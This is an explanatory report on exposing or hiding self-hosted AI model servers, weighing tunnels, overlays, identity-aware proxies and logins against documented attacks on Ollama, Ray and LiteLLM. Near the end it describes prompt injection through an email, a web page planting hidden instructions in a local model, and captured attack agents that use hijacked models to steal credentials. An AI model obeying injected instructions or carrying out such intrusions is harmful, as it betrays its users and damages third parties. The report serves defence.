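Tor, a network of relays that conceals who is communicating with whom, has long offered services that accept no inbound connections. According to the Tor Project's *Protocol overview*, the server chooses several relays as introduction points and builds outgoing circuits (paths through other relays) to them. It then uploads a descriptor, a document that lists these introduction points. A client picks another relay as a rendezvous point and, through an introduction point, asks the server to meet it there. The server builds a new outgoing circuit to the rendezvous point, which joins this circuit to the client's. The client and server share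 a key that the rendezvous point doesn't have.

The service's name is its public key, written as 56 characters followed by ".onion". The service doesn't need a public DNS record or a certificate from a public authority, so it avoids both leaks that expose ordinary names. Anyone who learns the name can normally connect, but the operator can prevent this by turning on restricted discovery, formerly called client authorisation. Each permitted client generates a pair of keys and gives the public one to the operator. The server then encrypts its descriptor so that only those clients can read the list of introduction points. The protocol also defines a second check, in which the client would sign its request to the server, but the specification marks this as not implemented.

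A small team could put Ollama behind an onion service without opening an account with anyone. Tor also hides the server's location from the clients that connect to it, which a company rarely needs, and the extra relays add delay.

### A "dark" model in an office

OpenZiti's *Dark Model Endpoints* calls a model server "dark" if it has no listening port on any network. Its example is a financial firm that runs Llama 3.3 70B on its own vLLM servers to summarise loan documents and customer records. The firm also rents Claude for coding, GPT-4o-mini for quick lookups and a specially trained model on Bedrock for regulatory documents. An LLM gateway on the firm's own machines gives callers a single address for all four models.

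Suppose the firm connects two more programs to this system, a loan application in the cloud and an AI agent that drafts compliance reports. Each component has its own certificate.

| Identity | Where it runs | What the policy allows |
|---|---|---|
| Office model's connector | Beside vLLM, in the office | Offer the model to the gateway |
| LLM gateway | On the firm's internal machines | Connect to the office model and call the three rented ones |
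| Loan application | In the cloud | Connect to the gateway and use the office model |
| Compliance agent | In a temporary container | Connect to the gateway and use the office and Bedrock models |

When a loan officer requests a summary, the cloud application dials out to an OpenZiti router and presents its certificate. The overlay connects the application to the gateway. The gateway confirms that the application may use the office model, then sends the prompt over a second overlay connection to the connector beside vLLM. The office firewall admits no new connections, and the cloud application can't reach anything else in the office.

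If someone steals the application's certificate and key, the firm can revoke that identity without stopping the agent or replacing a shared password. NetFoundry says revoking the identity also closes existing connections immediately, whereas an SPA firewall typically leaves them open after the port closes.

Agents may need identities that last only a few minutes. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes another company's agent platform, which uses OpenZiti. The platform creates a certificate identity when an agent starts and deletes it when the agent stops, by default after five idle minutes. It also keeps passwords for outside tools in separate containers, so a malicious document can't make the agent's model reveal them. The paper presents no attack tests and lists tighter connection rules and hard spending limits as unfinished work. An agent with a valid identity can still misuse any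 model its policy allows.

OpenZiti's gateway can also choose a model based on the prompt's content. It first checks for keywords, which takes almost no time. If those don't determine the choice, it compares the prompt's meaning with known categories, which takes about 20 to 50 milliseconds. An optional small model can make the final decision in 200 to 500 milliseconds. A mistake could send customer data to an outside provider, though identity rules reduce this risk for some callers. In OpenZiti's example, the compliance team has no permission to use Claude, so the gateway would block its documents from being sent there. The research team may use all four models, so it doesn't have this protection.

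Routing by content also conflicts with another feature OpenZiti advertises, a "private share mode" in which the gateway's operator can't inspect traffic between client and model. A gateway has to read prompts to sort them by meaning, so a firm presumably has to choose between content routing and private share mode for any given request.

OpenZiti acknowledges that a firm with only cloud models may not need this approach, because private endpoints, an ordinary API gateway and a central login system already work well there. Its case is strongest for firms that use both cloud services and models on their own premises.

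### Tunnels that publish the model again

A tunnel hides the server's address, but it doesn't restrict who can use the service. In Cloudflare's setup guide, the operator installs the connector, chooses a public name and enters the application's local address, such as `http://localhost:8000`. Once the operator saves these settings, according to the guide, "All users on the Internet can now connect to this application". The guide covers access rules in a later module, so an operator who stops at this point leaves the model open to anyone, even though the machine has no open ports.

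The mistake is easy to make because the same products serve both purposes. Cloudflare uses the name Tunnel for both private access and public websites, though it documents them separately. On Tailscale, `tailscale serve` shares a service within the private network, while `tailscale funnel` shares it with the public internet once someone has enabled Funnel. If an operator runs both commands for the same port, the later one applies. The Ollama guide from ngrok, another tunnel company, puts the model on a public address and presents adding a password as an optional step.

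Strangers find these services by name. In July 2023, the security blogger tprynn (2023) searched the certificate logs for Tailscale's domain and found a few thousand names. A scan of the three ports that Funnel allows turned up home-automation systems, media servers, people's personal files and software-development tools, some of which looked easy to break into. tprynn suggested adding a random part to each name and using wildcard certificates to keep the full name out of the logs.

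The same method works for AI services. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, describes how the security company Intruder collected about two million hosts, partly from certificate logs, by looking for names that began with "ai" or "llm" or mentioned popular AI tools. Intruder found more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model and sent each one "Hello". About 31% answered without requiring a login. Marr doesn't say how many were behind tunnels, but a tunnel with a descriptive public name would have been just as easy to find.

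The largest study of tunnels predates the rush to self-host language models. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Port Forwarding Services Are Forwarding Security Risks*, collected domain names from passive DNS data between June and December 2022 and found 275,513 reachable websites behind ngrok and Oray, a Chinese service. Only 7.05% of the 46,110 reachable ngrok sites used ngrok's own password check. The rest were not necessarily open, since many websites have their own login page. Among sites that gave access to sensitive data or equipment, 18.57% had no authentication at all.

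Some of these tunnels didn't even hide the server's address. At the time, ngrok put the customer's public IP address in the names of its free tunnels, so anyone who saw a name containing "103-90-249-114" could tell that the address was 103.90.249.114.

Blocking inbound connections can't prevent this kind of exposure, because an employee or an intruder can start a tunnel from inside. Wang and colleagues found criminals using tunnelling services to control infected computers. To stop unapproved tunnels, an organisation must also restrict outgoing connections and allow only those to its chosen relays.

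For a tunnel that the operator does want, the remedy is to create the access rule, which sets who may log in, before the public route. Cloudflare's *Add a self-hosted application* follows this order. It also tells operators to check the token that Cloudflare attaches to each approved request, which the connector can do for them. With this check in place, if someone later adds a second public name without an access rule, requests through that name will fail because they lack the token. Operators can quickly test the setup by opening the public address on a phone without logging in.

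### What moves to the relay

Critics object that a port is still listening somewhere. OpenZiti concedes this in a post about servers without listening ports, saying that the ports are on its routers, which are on the internet. A scanner can find the routers, and their software must handle a stranger's connection before rejecting it. Wang and colleagues found flaws in Oray's protocols, for example. An outage at a relay can also cut off every model behind it.

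OpenZiti replies that a stranger can do little with a router. A caller needs a certificate or similar proof of identity to join the overlay, and then needs permission to use each service. A company with 50 model servers also has only a few exposed relays to patch. Like VPN gateways, these relays are better suited than Ollama to handling connections from strangers.

An intruder who takes over a relay that decrypts traffic could read prompts and change answers. If the relay only forwards encrypted data, the intruder could still see who is calling and how often, and could cut callers off. In either case, the system that manages identities is a more serious target. Tailscale's coordination server never holds a device's private key, but devices rely on it for the list of public keys that belong to their network. An intruder who took over that server might be able to add their own device, so a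 login on the model itself is still worth having.

Customers who don't want to trust a vendor's relay can often run their own. Zscaler offers relays for customers to host, and NetFoundry sells a version of OpenZiti that works without an internet connection. These relays don't have to be public if every caller is inside the organisation. Otherwise, the organisation has to maintain a relay on the internet, so it has an exposed machine again. A break-in there no longer leads straight to the model, unless the relay also controls who gets access.

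## The case for staying reachable and checking every request

The last group in this dispute recommends something close to a relay that checks each caller before forwarding a request. This group would give users a public gateway and focus on checking every person, device and request that arrives. They see little value in hiding the gateway, because its checks have to withstand attackers who know where it is.

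Google is the best-known example. After Operation Aurora, a 2009 hacking campaign that hit the company, Google redesigned how its employees reach internal applications and called the result BeyondCorp. Its first paper on the design, *BeyondCorp* (2014), argues that an attacker who gets past a company's firewall has fairly easy access to everything behind it, and that mobile and cloud technology make the firewall harder to maintain. Google therefore stopped treating its internal network as privileged and moved its corporate applications to the internet. Google's *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive* gives the rule for new staff: they can reach their tools from anywhere if they use a company laptop. (It admits that this is slightly oversimplified.)

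The strongest argument for this approach is that a company needs these checks anyway. The government agencies that favour private networks also want every connection inside those networks authenticated. If a login can stop an intruder on a colleague's laptop, it should also stop a stranger on the internet. Staff who know a service is public have more reason to test and patch it.

Google's experience shows that a very large company can work this way, but the papers describe a design and don't compare break-ins before and after the move. The move also took a lot of preparation. Duo Security's *Moving Beyond the Perimeter* describes how Google mapped and simulated its employees' work so that nothing broke as the company left the old network.

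### What the US government asked for

In January 2022, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned similar ideas into policy for civilian agencies in memorandum M-22-09, the *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022). OMB told each agency to choose at least one internal system of moderate sensitivity that was not on the internet and make it fully and safely usable over the internet within a year. The agency first needed monitoring, protection against floods of traffic, and enforced access rules. OMB also told agencies to treat all their applications as if they were connected to the internet and to test them accordingly.

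M-22-09 appears to still be in force. In January 2026, OMB withdrew two other security memoranda from the same period, M-22-18 and M-23-16, which dealt with how software suppliers vouch for their products. Neither Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) nor Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) lists M-22-09 as withdrawn. But its main deadlines have passed. Training Camp's *OMB M-22-09 Explained* gives the general deadline as the end of the 2024 fiscal year.

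The memorandum is weaker support for exposing model servers than it first seems. It called for each agency to make one system reachable from the internet, with protections in place first, and it didn't require agencies to give every internal server a public address.

The main US technical guide to zero trust goes further towards hiding. *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), which the standards agency NIST published in 2020, says that users should be able to work without first passing through the company's network. But it also says that the resources themselves should not accept arbitrary connections from the internet and may be impossible to discover except through a gateway. One benefit, it says, is that attackers can't find them by scanning. It includes software-defined perimeters among the ways to build a zero-trust system. The guide therefore supports a reachable gateway with hidden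 servers behind it.

### An identity-aware proxy, step by step

The gateway in this design is an identity-aware proxy, which checks the user and device before forwarding each request. For example, a company might put one at chat.example.com, in front of an Ollama server with the private address 10.0.2.20.

1. **First contact.** An employee's laptop looks up the name, gets the proxy's public address and opens an encrypted connection. The request carries no proof of identity, so the proxy redirects the browser to the company's sign-in page.
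2. **Sign-in.** The employee enters a password and confirms it with a second factor, such as a hardware key.
3. **Device check.** The laptop proves which machine it is with a certificate that the company installed, as in mutual TLS. The proxy then checks what the company knows about that machine. *BeyondCorp* (2016), a later paper on how Google built its system, describes an inventory service that continuously collects changes in the state of known devices. Google's gateways can require a device to have a minimum level of trust.
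4. **Short-lived token.** The sign-in system issues a signed token that identifies the user and expires after, say, an hour. The browser sends it with every later request, and the proxy verifies the signature.
5. **Decision on each request.** The proxy compares the user, the device and the requested action with the company's rules. Ollama uses different web paths for chatting and for deleting models, so the proxy can let all employees chat but only two administrators delete models. It forwards permitted requests to 10.0.2.20.
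6. **Logging.** The proxy records who made the request, from which device, and whether it allowed it. Ollama couldn't do this alone, because it has no user accounts.

In NIST's terms, the policy engine makes the decision, and the policy enforcement point blocks or forwards the traffic. Google put both in central systems so that each application's developers didn't have to write their own checks.

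A visitor's phone in the same office can't get past the proxy, because the proxy requires a token and ignores the shared IP address. This avoids the main weakness of single-packet authorization.

How quickly the company can withdraw access depends on step 5. If an employee signs in at 10:00 and the company closes the account at 10:05, a proxy that checks only the token will keep accepting requests until the token expires at 11:00. A proxy that also looks up the account will reject the next request. In either case, an answer the model has already started sending will normally finish.

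A program that calls the model overnight has nobody to enter a password. It needs its own identity, usually a certificate or a secret that it exchanges for short-lived tokens, and the company has to store that secret safely.

All of this fails if callers can bypass the proxy. The Ollama server must accept connections only from the proxy, so the company still needs a private address or a firewall rule.

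### What a scanner still sees

A scanner that probes the proxy finds port 443 open, receives the proxy's certificate and gets a redirect to a sign-in page. The redirect often reveals which company provides the sign-in service. The proxy's name is probably in the public certificate logs too, and a name like vllm.example.com reveals what is behind the proxy.

The scanner doesn't receive the list of models, the version of Ollama or anything else the model server would have sent. If the proxy handles every path the same way, a request for a model list gets the same redirect as a request for a page that doesn't exist. In the terms used for the five set-ups, the proxy is discoverable and reachable, but the model is usable only by people the company has authorised.

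Checks built into the AI software reveal more. Ray, for example, is a program that spreads AI workloads over many machines. When someone submits a job to a protected Ray cluster without a token, the error message includes "Missing authentication token". Users following Ray's instructions look for this message to confirm that the login works, but a stranger who sees it also learns that a service there expects a token.

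A company that uses a public gateway is betting, as with a relay, that one gateway is easier to keep secure than many different model servers.

### How public model APIs protect themselves

Companies that sell access to models can't hide them, because anyone may become a customer. They publish the models' addresses in their documentation and rely on several other controls.

The most common way to check requests is with an API key, a long random string that a customer's program sends with each request. The provider uses it to identify and bill the account. Guessing a key is impractical. A key with 128 random bits has 2^128 possible values, so a guesser trying 26.5 million a second, the rate at which Censys sends probes, would need about 2 × 10^23 years on average. But anyone who obtains a copy of the key can use it until the owner cancels it.

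OAuth, a standard for delegating access, limits what someone can do with a copied credential. The user signs in with the provider and approves what an application may do, and the application receives a token that covers only those actions and soon expires. The 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol specification base their authorisation rules on OAuth but make authorisation optional, which helps explain why Censys could list the tools on thousands of MCP servers without logging in.

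Rate limits restrict how much a caller can do in a given time. A common method gives each key a bucket of credits that refills steadily. If the bucket holds B requests and refills at r requests a minute, the key allows at most B + rt requests in t minutes. With B = 60 and r = 60, the limit is 60 + 60 × 60 = 3,660 requests in an hour. At two cents a request, a thief using the key could run up a bill of at most $73.20 in that hour. With no limit, a thief sending 50 requests a second would run up $3,600 in the same time. Model providers usually also limit the number of tokens (pieces of text) per minute, because one long prompt can cost more than hundreds of short ones.

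Some providers let customers restrict a key to certain IP addresses. This is effective against a thief elsewhere on the internet, because the thief would have to receive replies at one of those addresses. It is less useful for staff who travel, and it doesn't block anyone who shares an approved address.

Providers of related services have begun to make authentication the default. *Cloudflare AI Gateway Makes Authentication One-Way* (2026) reports that Cloudflare now requires authentication on new gateways, which sit between applications and model providers. Once authentication is on, customers can't turn it off.

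### Is hiding only obscurity?

Critics of hiding often appeal to a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. He wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured the system. Only the key should have to stay secret, since a key is easy to replace. On this view, an operator should assume that attackers know the server's address, software and configuration.

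The principle is a strong argument against relying on secret addresses. A random IPv6 address can be as hard to guess as a good password, but it works poorly as a secret key because every caller has to send it unencrypted. Network operators see it in each packet, and DNS and certificate logs may publish it.

Iroh, which makes software for connecting devices directly, reached the same conclusion about its relays. McKelvey (2026) points out in *Protect your relays* that a relay's address is in every copy of the customer's application and visible to anyone watching a connection begin. McKelvey calls the address "a credential you can't revoke". Relays that customers set up from June 2026 onwards accept only devices with a valid token. Older relays stay open unless their owners change a setting.

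Supporters of single-packet authorization reply that it passes Kerckhoffs's test, which requires a system to stay secure even if the attacker knows everything except the keys.

| Protection | What stops an attacker who knows everything but the keys? |
|---|---|
| Unusual port or secret name | Nothing |
| Private address | The attacker still needs a way into the network |
| Silent server that waits for a signed packet | The attacker can't produce the packet |
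| Public gateway with a login | The attacker can't log in, but can send input to the login code |

The reply is right about the silent server, which depends on a key for its safety, just as a login does. Scanners can't see the server because it requires that key, so calling it security through obscurity mistakes the effect for the cause.

Critics make a stronger point when they ask why a company should run two key checks. The signed packet helps only when the login has a flaw and the two checks fail separately. For example, if attackers have a 2% chance of getting past one check in a given year and an unrelated 1% chance of getting past the other, their chance of getting past both is 0.02%. But if an employee keeps both keys on one laptop, someone who takes over the laptop gets past both checks. The signed packet is therefore most valuable in front of software with a weak or missing login,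 which includes a lot of AI software.

### Ray as a test case

Ray shows the risk of leaving all of a program's security to the network. Users submit code, called jobs, and Ray runs it on every machine in a cluster. Until late 2025, Ray had no login of its own, so anyone who could reach a cluster's dashboard could run code there.

In November 2023, researchers published five security flaws in Ray. Its developer, Anyscale, had fixed four by the end of the month, two of them before the flaws became public. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was Ray's lack of a login. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) denied that this was a vulnerability "or even a bug". Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run other people's code, so users must keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. The company had considered adding a login but feared that people would rely on it too much and neglect network security.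 It still promised to add one later as an extra layer of protection.

Attackers were already using open clusters. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the first known campaign to September 2023 through March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay*, the report that revealed the campaign, found that attackers had controlled some machines for at least seven months. Many machines still held their owners' command histories, which could contain passwords.

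The attacks returned on a larger scale. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a campaign that Oligo found in November 2025 and may have begun in September 2024. The attackers sent jobs to addresses across the internet and waited to see which clusters contacted a server they monitored. They then used Ray's scheduler to run their software on every machine in a cluster. They mostly mined cryptocurrency, keeping processor use to about 60% so that owners wouldn't notice, and shut down other criminals' mining programs.

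The stolen computing power was valuable. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of renting one A100, a common AI chip, at $3–4 an hour, so eight of them for a week would cost $4,000–5,400.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also report more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, up from a few thousand. That total is doubtful, because elsewhere they give over 200,000 and call it a tenfold increase, which would put the earlier number at about 20,000. They also acknowledge that some of the servers are decoys. The attacks are much better documented than the total.

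Anyscale's advice would have protected all these clusters, but many operators didn't follow it. Requiring a login would also have stopped these attacks, which simply used Ray's normal functions.

Being off the internet did not always protect Ray either. Another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, let a malicious web page run commands on a developer's laptop. Saglam (2026) explains how in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading another site's data. The attackers' page made its own domain name point to the laptop's loopback address, so the browser treated Ray as part of the same site. Ray tried to recognise browsers by a label in their requests, but Firefox and Safari let pages change that label. In August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it.

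A login blocks this attack because the page can't read or guess the token. Saglam, writing for Anyscale, now calls isolation and authentication "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other", a clear change from the company's position in 2023.

### How Ray's login became the default

Ray added token authentication in version 2.52.0. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, wrote that users would have to opt out of it, but the released version had it "disabled" by default, according to Ray's *Token Authentication*.

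The security company VulnCheck treated that as a new flaw and rated it 9.3 out of 10 in *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled By Default Insecure Configuration*. VulnCheck withdrew the report six days later after a dispute, according to *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The stated reasons were that the report didn't identify a valid vulnerability under Ray's security model and that it overlapped with the 2023 entry, which NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still marks as disputed.

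Ray has since changed its defaults in stages.

| Ray version | Available from | Login |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | – | None |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | 26 November 2025 | Available, but off by default |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | 2 October 2026 | On by default for some local clusters |
| 2.61 | Not yet released on 29 November 2026 | On by default for every cluster |

The third row needs some explanation. Ray's documentation says that version 2.59 creates a token automatically when a script starts a new cluster on its own machine. The command `ray start --head` sets up a login only if a token already exists. Otherwise, Ray prints a warning and starts without a login. Operators use that command to build clusters of many machines, so a careless operator can still create the kind of open cluster the ShadowRay attackers looked for.

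According to Ray's development documentation, version 2.61 closes this gap by making the same command fail if there is no token, unless the operator explicitly turns the login off. On 29 November, the current release on PyPI, the main repository for Python software, was still 2.60.1. Existing clusters also keep their old behaviour until someone upgrades them. pepy.tech's *ray* listed eight versions that together made up over half of a recent quarter's downloads, all older than 2.59. Most of that quarter came before 2.59 was released, though, so the figures are weak evidence of how quickly users will upgrade.

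Ray's login is also much weaker than an identity-aware proxy. All of a cluster's users share one token that never expires, so Ray can't distinguish between them or remove one person's access without replacing the token for everyone. The token crosses the network in readable form unless the operator adds encryption, so Ray's documentation still warns against putting an unencrypted cluster directly on the internet. Anyscale had reasonably worried that a login would create a false sense of security, but it should have included one and explained its limits, because leaving it out left clusters open to the attackers. Software can refuse to start without a token, but it can't easily check whether the operator has set up a firewall.

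### Login defaults in other model servers

Few popular model servers require a login by default. In the table, the entries for vLLM and LiteLLM describe their 2025 releases.

| Program | Listens by default on | Login by default | How to require one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Its own machine only | No | Put a proxy in front of it |
| vLLM | All of the machine's addresses | No | Start it with an API key |
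| LiteLLM | All of the machine's addresses | No | Set a master key |
| TorchServe | Its own machine only | Yes | Already on |

TorchServe, an older model server from the PyTorch project that is no longer actively maintained, shows that a safer default is practical. PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API* explains that the server creates a file of three keys when it starts, so an owner can let someone run models without letting them add or remove any. The keys expire after 60 minutes by default, according to PyTorch's *Token authorization API*.

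Ollama's loopback setting protects it by default, but it has no other protection once somebody changes that setting. vLLM starts with neither a key nor a network restriction, so its operator has to add one from the beginning. A key covers only web paths that begin with /v1. vLLM's security guide warns that other sensitive functions on the same port remain open, and recommends a proxy that passes on only approved paths.

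LiteLLM has better controls, but the operator has to turn them on. An operator who sets a master key and connects a database can issue each user a separate key and set spending limits. If no master key is set, LiteLLM doesn't check callers at all. Because it usually holds the owner's keys for several paid model providers, a stranger who finds it can then run up bills with all of them.

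## Which attacks hiding stops and which it does not

Hiding an open LiteLLM gateway stops strangers from finding it by scanning and running up bills. It does not stop a thief who copies provider keys from an employee's laptop, because the thief can run up the same bills without connecting to the gateway. The value of hiding the gateway therefore depends on how often attacks begin with scanning.

### Attacks that begin with a scan

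Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama, publicly recorded as CVE-2026-7482. Ollama lets callers build a new model from a file they upload. An attacker could upload a file whose declared size was far larger than the data it held. Ollama didn't check the size, so it read past the end of the data into neighbouring memory and copied what was there into the new model. The attacker could then use Ollama's own publishing function to send that model to another server. The copied memory could include other people's prompts, API keys and company code.

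ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) advises owners to install version 0.17.1, which fixes the flaw. Many owners probably heard about the flaw late. MITRE's *Ollama heap out-of-bounds read in GGUF tensor parsing leaks server process memory* (2026) dates its public disclosure to 25 February, but Cyera published its advisory on 5 May. Anyone who noticed the earlier disclosure may have had almost ten weeks to exploit the flaw.

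A private address would have stopped strangers from sending the first request. A firewall that opens the port only after receiving a signed packet would also have stopped them, unless they shared an address the firewall had admitted and the port was still open. An outbound-only connector would have stopped them too, if its relay checked who was connecting.

A proxy with a login would have stopped strangers too, by rejecting their requests before Ollama's faulty code ran. The attack, which Cyera calls "unauthenticated", needs no password because Ollama doesn't require one. An employee with a valid login could still have read colleagues' prompts this way, unless the proxy let ordinary users chat but not create models.

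A login doesn't protect against a flaw in code that runs before the login, as with Heartbleed, or in a part of the program that the login doesn't cover, such as vLLM's paths outside /v1. Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026, and attackers could exploit 34 of them without logging in or tricking a user into doing anything (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). This is good evidence against relying on a login alone, though the 43 flaws cover all kinds of software.

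Some attackers can use an exposed server without exploiting a software flaw. On 12 June 2026, the security company Sysdig watched someone use an open Ollama server to run an automated attack tool. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes how the tool sent the model a separate request for each stage of a break-in, such as identifying a target's software or finding passwords in copied files. The model chose the next step and ordinary software carried it out. The tool used the server for about eight and a half hours that day and another six and a half on 14 June. Some of its requests were for commercial models that Ollama doesn't offer, so Clark concludes that the tool's developer had switched from a paid service to free use of someone else's server.

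A private address, a signed packet or a login would have kept this developer out. But that would have protected only the server's owner, because the developer could have moved to another open server or paid for a model. The tool's targets were all private practice machines. Clark acknowledges that the tool may have a legitimate purpose, although using someone else's server to build it is illegal.

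In another case, the attackers' software looked for models to take over. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that Symantec captured in the summer of 2026, when the agent's operators sent its full instructions to a decoy. The instructions were to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

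The agent's possible targets include model servers, gateways to paid models, forgotten test systems and MCP servers. Most AI tools accept requests in the same format, which OpenAI introduced, so one scanner can find many kinds of tools. The decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so the capture shows what the operators wanted to do but not how often they succeeded.

Attackers also tried to log in to the same decoy with stolen API keys. A working key gets an attacker past a login, but only if the attacker can reach the server.

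| Attack | Private address | Signed packet | Login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama memory leak | Stops strangers | Stops most strangers | Stops strangers, if a proxy checks it first |
| Attack tool running on an open Ollama server | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Agent that takes over exposed models | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it unless the agent has a stolen key |
| Flaw in code that runs before the login | Stops strangers | Stops most strangers | Doesn't stop it |

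Attacks on AI software are a small share of all attacks so far. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws whose exploitation became known in the first half of 2026, 28 of them in AI products, including Ollama, LiteLLM, n8n and Ray. Some attackers who broke into Langflow, a program for building AI workflows, collected passwords and keys, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. Attackers who find one system by scanning can therefore steal keys that let them into others without a scan.

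### Stolen keys and cloud accounts

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) describes how criminals take over companies' access to AI models. It draws on several break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The attackers most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Developers had published some of these credentials by mistake in public code repositories.

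Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, cites Google's finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents. At some organisations, the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the attackers' access. These are the worst cases among companies that called in investigators, so we can infer little from them about the cost of a typical theft.

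*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes an attack that made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours. A limit of 60 requests a minute with a starting allowance of 60, as in the earlier example, would have allowed fewer than 29,000 in that time. But a limit on each key isn't enough if the intruder can make new ones. One attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts while watching the victim's bill. A spending cap on the whole organisation would work better, provided the stolen account can't raise it.

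Criminals also resell the access. Sugue reports that one service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while a victim company paid almost $1 million for the computing.

Hiding helps against some of these thefts. If a company has closed the public route to its hosted models, a stolen model key doesn't work from outside. A stolen cloud credential can be much more powerful, because it may let the thief change the company's settings. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had never turned on the AI services that the attackers used, so it had no endpoint to hide, and the attackers created what they needed.

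A second sign-in factor doesn't always help either. One group used a fake portal to persuade people to copy an access token from a real AI service where they were already logged in. The token showed that the person had already passed the password and second-factor checks, so the group could get in without passing them. A device certificate that the proxy checks on every request could stop this, since the group would have the token but not the device's private key.

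Malware can collect both, along with any keys for a VPN or single-packet authorization. IT Brief reports that some criminals now look for AI keys in the configuration files of coding assistants, and that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026.

### Reaching a hidden model through a browser or server

An attacker can sometimes reach a private model without entering the network, by getting a machine already inside to send the request. In August 2026, the security company Oasis Security disclosed such a weakness in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents in isolated environments. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) explains how a web page could take control of the Ollama server on a visitor's computer.

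The page uses its domain name to trick the browser, as in the attack on Ray. Ollama would normally detect this by checking which name a request was meant for. But it skips the check when it listens on more than the loopback address, and NemoClaw had set it to listen on all addresses. A page could then add hidden instructions to the model that would affect every later conversation.

A private address doesn't stop this attack, because the request comes from the same machine. A firewall that opens only after receiving a signed packet doesn't stop it either, because the request never reaches the firewall. Requiring a login does stop it, as it does for Ray. Ollama's default setting would also have helped, because the server still checks host names when it listens only on loopback.

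Version 0.0.35 of NemoClaw fixed the problem on macOS and Linux. As of 25 August, one Windows set-up had only a warning, not a fix, and nobody had reported a real attack. Oasis tested the full attack on a Mac with Firefox.

Servers can create a similar route. Many web applications fetch addresses that users give them, for example to show a preview of a link. If an application doesn't restrict those addresses, a stranger can enter one that works only inside the company's network. The application then makes the request from its own private address and may show the stranger the response. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery.

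In the earlier private-network example, a flaw of this kind in the chat application would let a stranger send requests to Ollama through the only machine the firewall allows to reach it. The attack tool that Sysdig captured has a function that uses such flaws to look for services on internal networks.

The main fix for forged requests is to limit which addresses the application can fetch. A login on the model also helps, unless the application adds its own password to every request it sends. An overlay can reduce the risk if only the part of the application that needs the model has the identity needed to reach it. If the whole machine can use the overlay, a forged request may get through.

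### Poisoned packages, prompt injection and insiders

Model servers depend on many third-party packages. An attacker who takes over one can add malicious code to it, and the next routine update brings that code into the private network. The code can read files and connect to the model like any other program on the machine, and it can send data out over an ordinary outgoing connection. The attacker does not need to scan for the server or connect to it from outside, so blocking incoming connections does not stop the attack.

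Operators can reduce this risk by pinning package versions, checking who built the packages and limiting outgoing connections. AI coding tools add another route for attacks because they follow instructions stored in a project's files. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* suggests that security teams may need to inspect those instructions as well as the packages.

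Prompt injection works through the text a model reads. For example, an employee asks an agent to summarise an email, and a sentence in the email tells the agent to send the company's customer list to an outside address. The model may follow that instruction because it cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those in the email. The email arrives through the company's normal mail system, so the agent reads it whether or not its model has a public address.

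Even attackers take precautions against this. The tool Sysdig captured included a warning to its model to treat text from a target as data and never as instructions. Such warnings can help, but limits on what the agent can do are more dependable. Bhangale's perimeter rules, for example, would still stop the agent from copying a dataset to an outside project.

Insiders already have permission to connect, whether they are employees who misuse their access or people who took the job to get it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that the median time to discover an intrusion was 122 days in cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get hired remotely under false identities, compared with 14 days across all its 2025 investigations. Separate accounts and request logs, which an identity-aware proxy provides, are more useful against insiders than a hidden address.

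### Flaws in the hiding layer

Private networks usually have a VPN gateway on the internet, and attackers exploited several of these in the autumn of 2026. Adair (2026), in *A Series of Unauthenticated Events*, describes an attack that the security company Volexity discovered in the first week of October. An unknown group took over an Ivanti Connect Secure VPN gateway that had every available update. It combined several flaws to get past the login, run its own code and gain full control of the machine. Kovacs (2026), in *Ivanti Patches Two More Zero-Days Exploited in Connect Secure Attack Chain*, reports that Ivanti released fixes for two more of the flaws about a month later. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists.)

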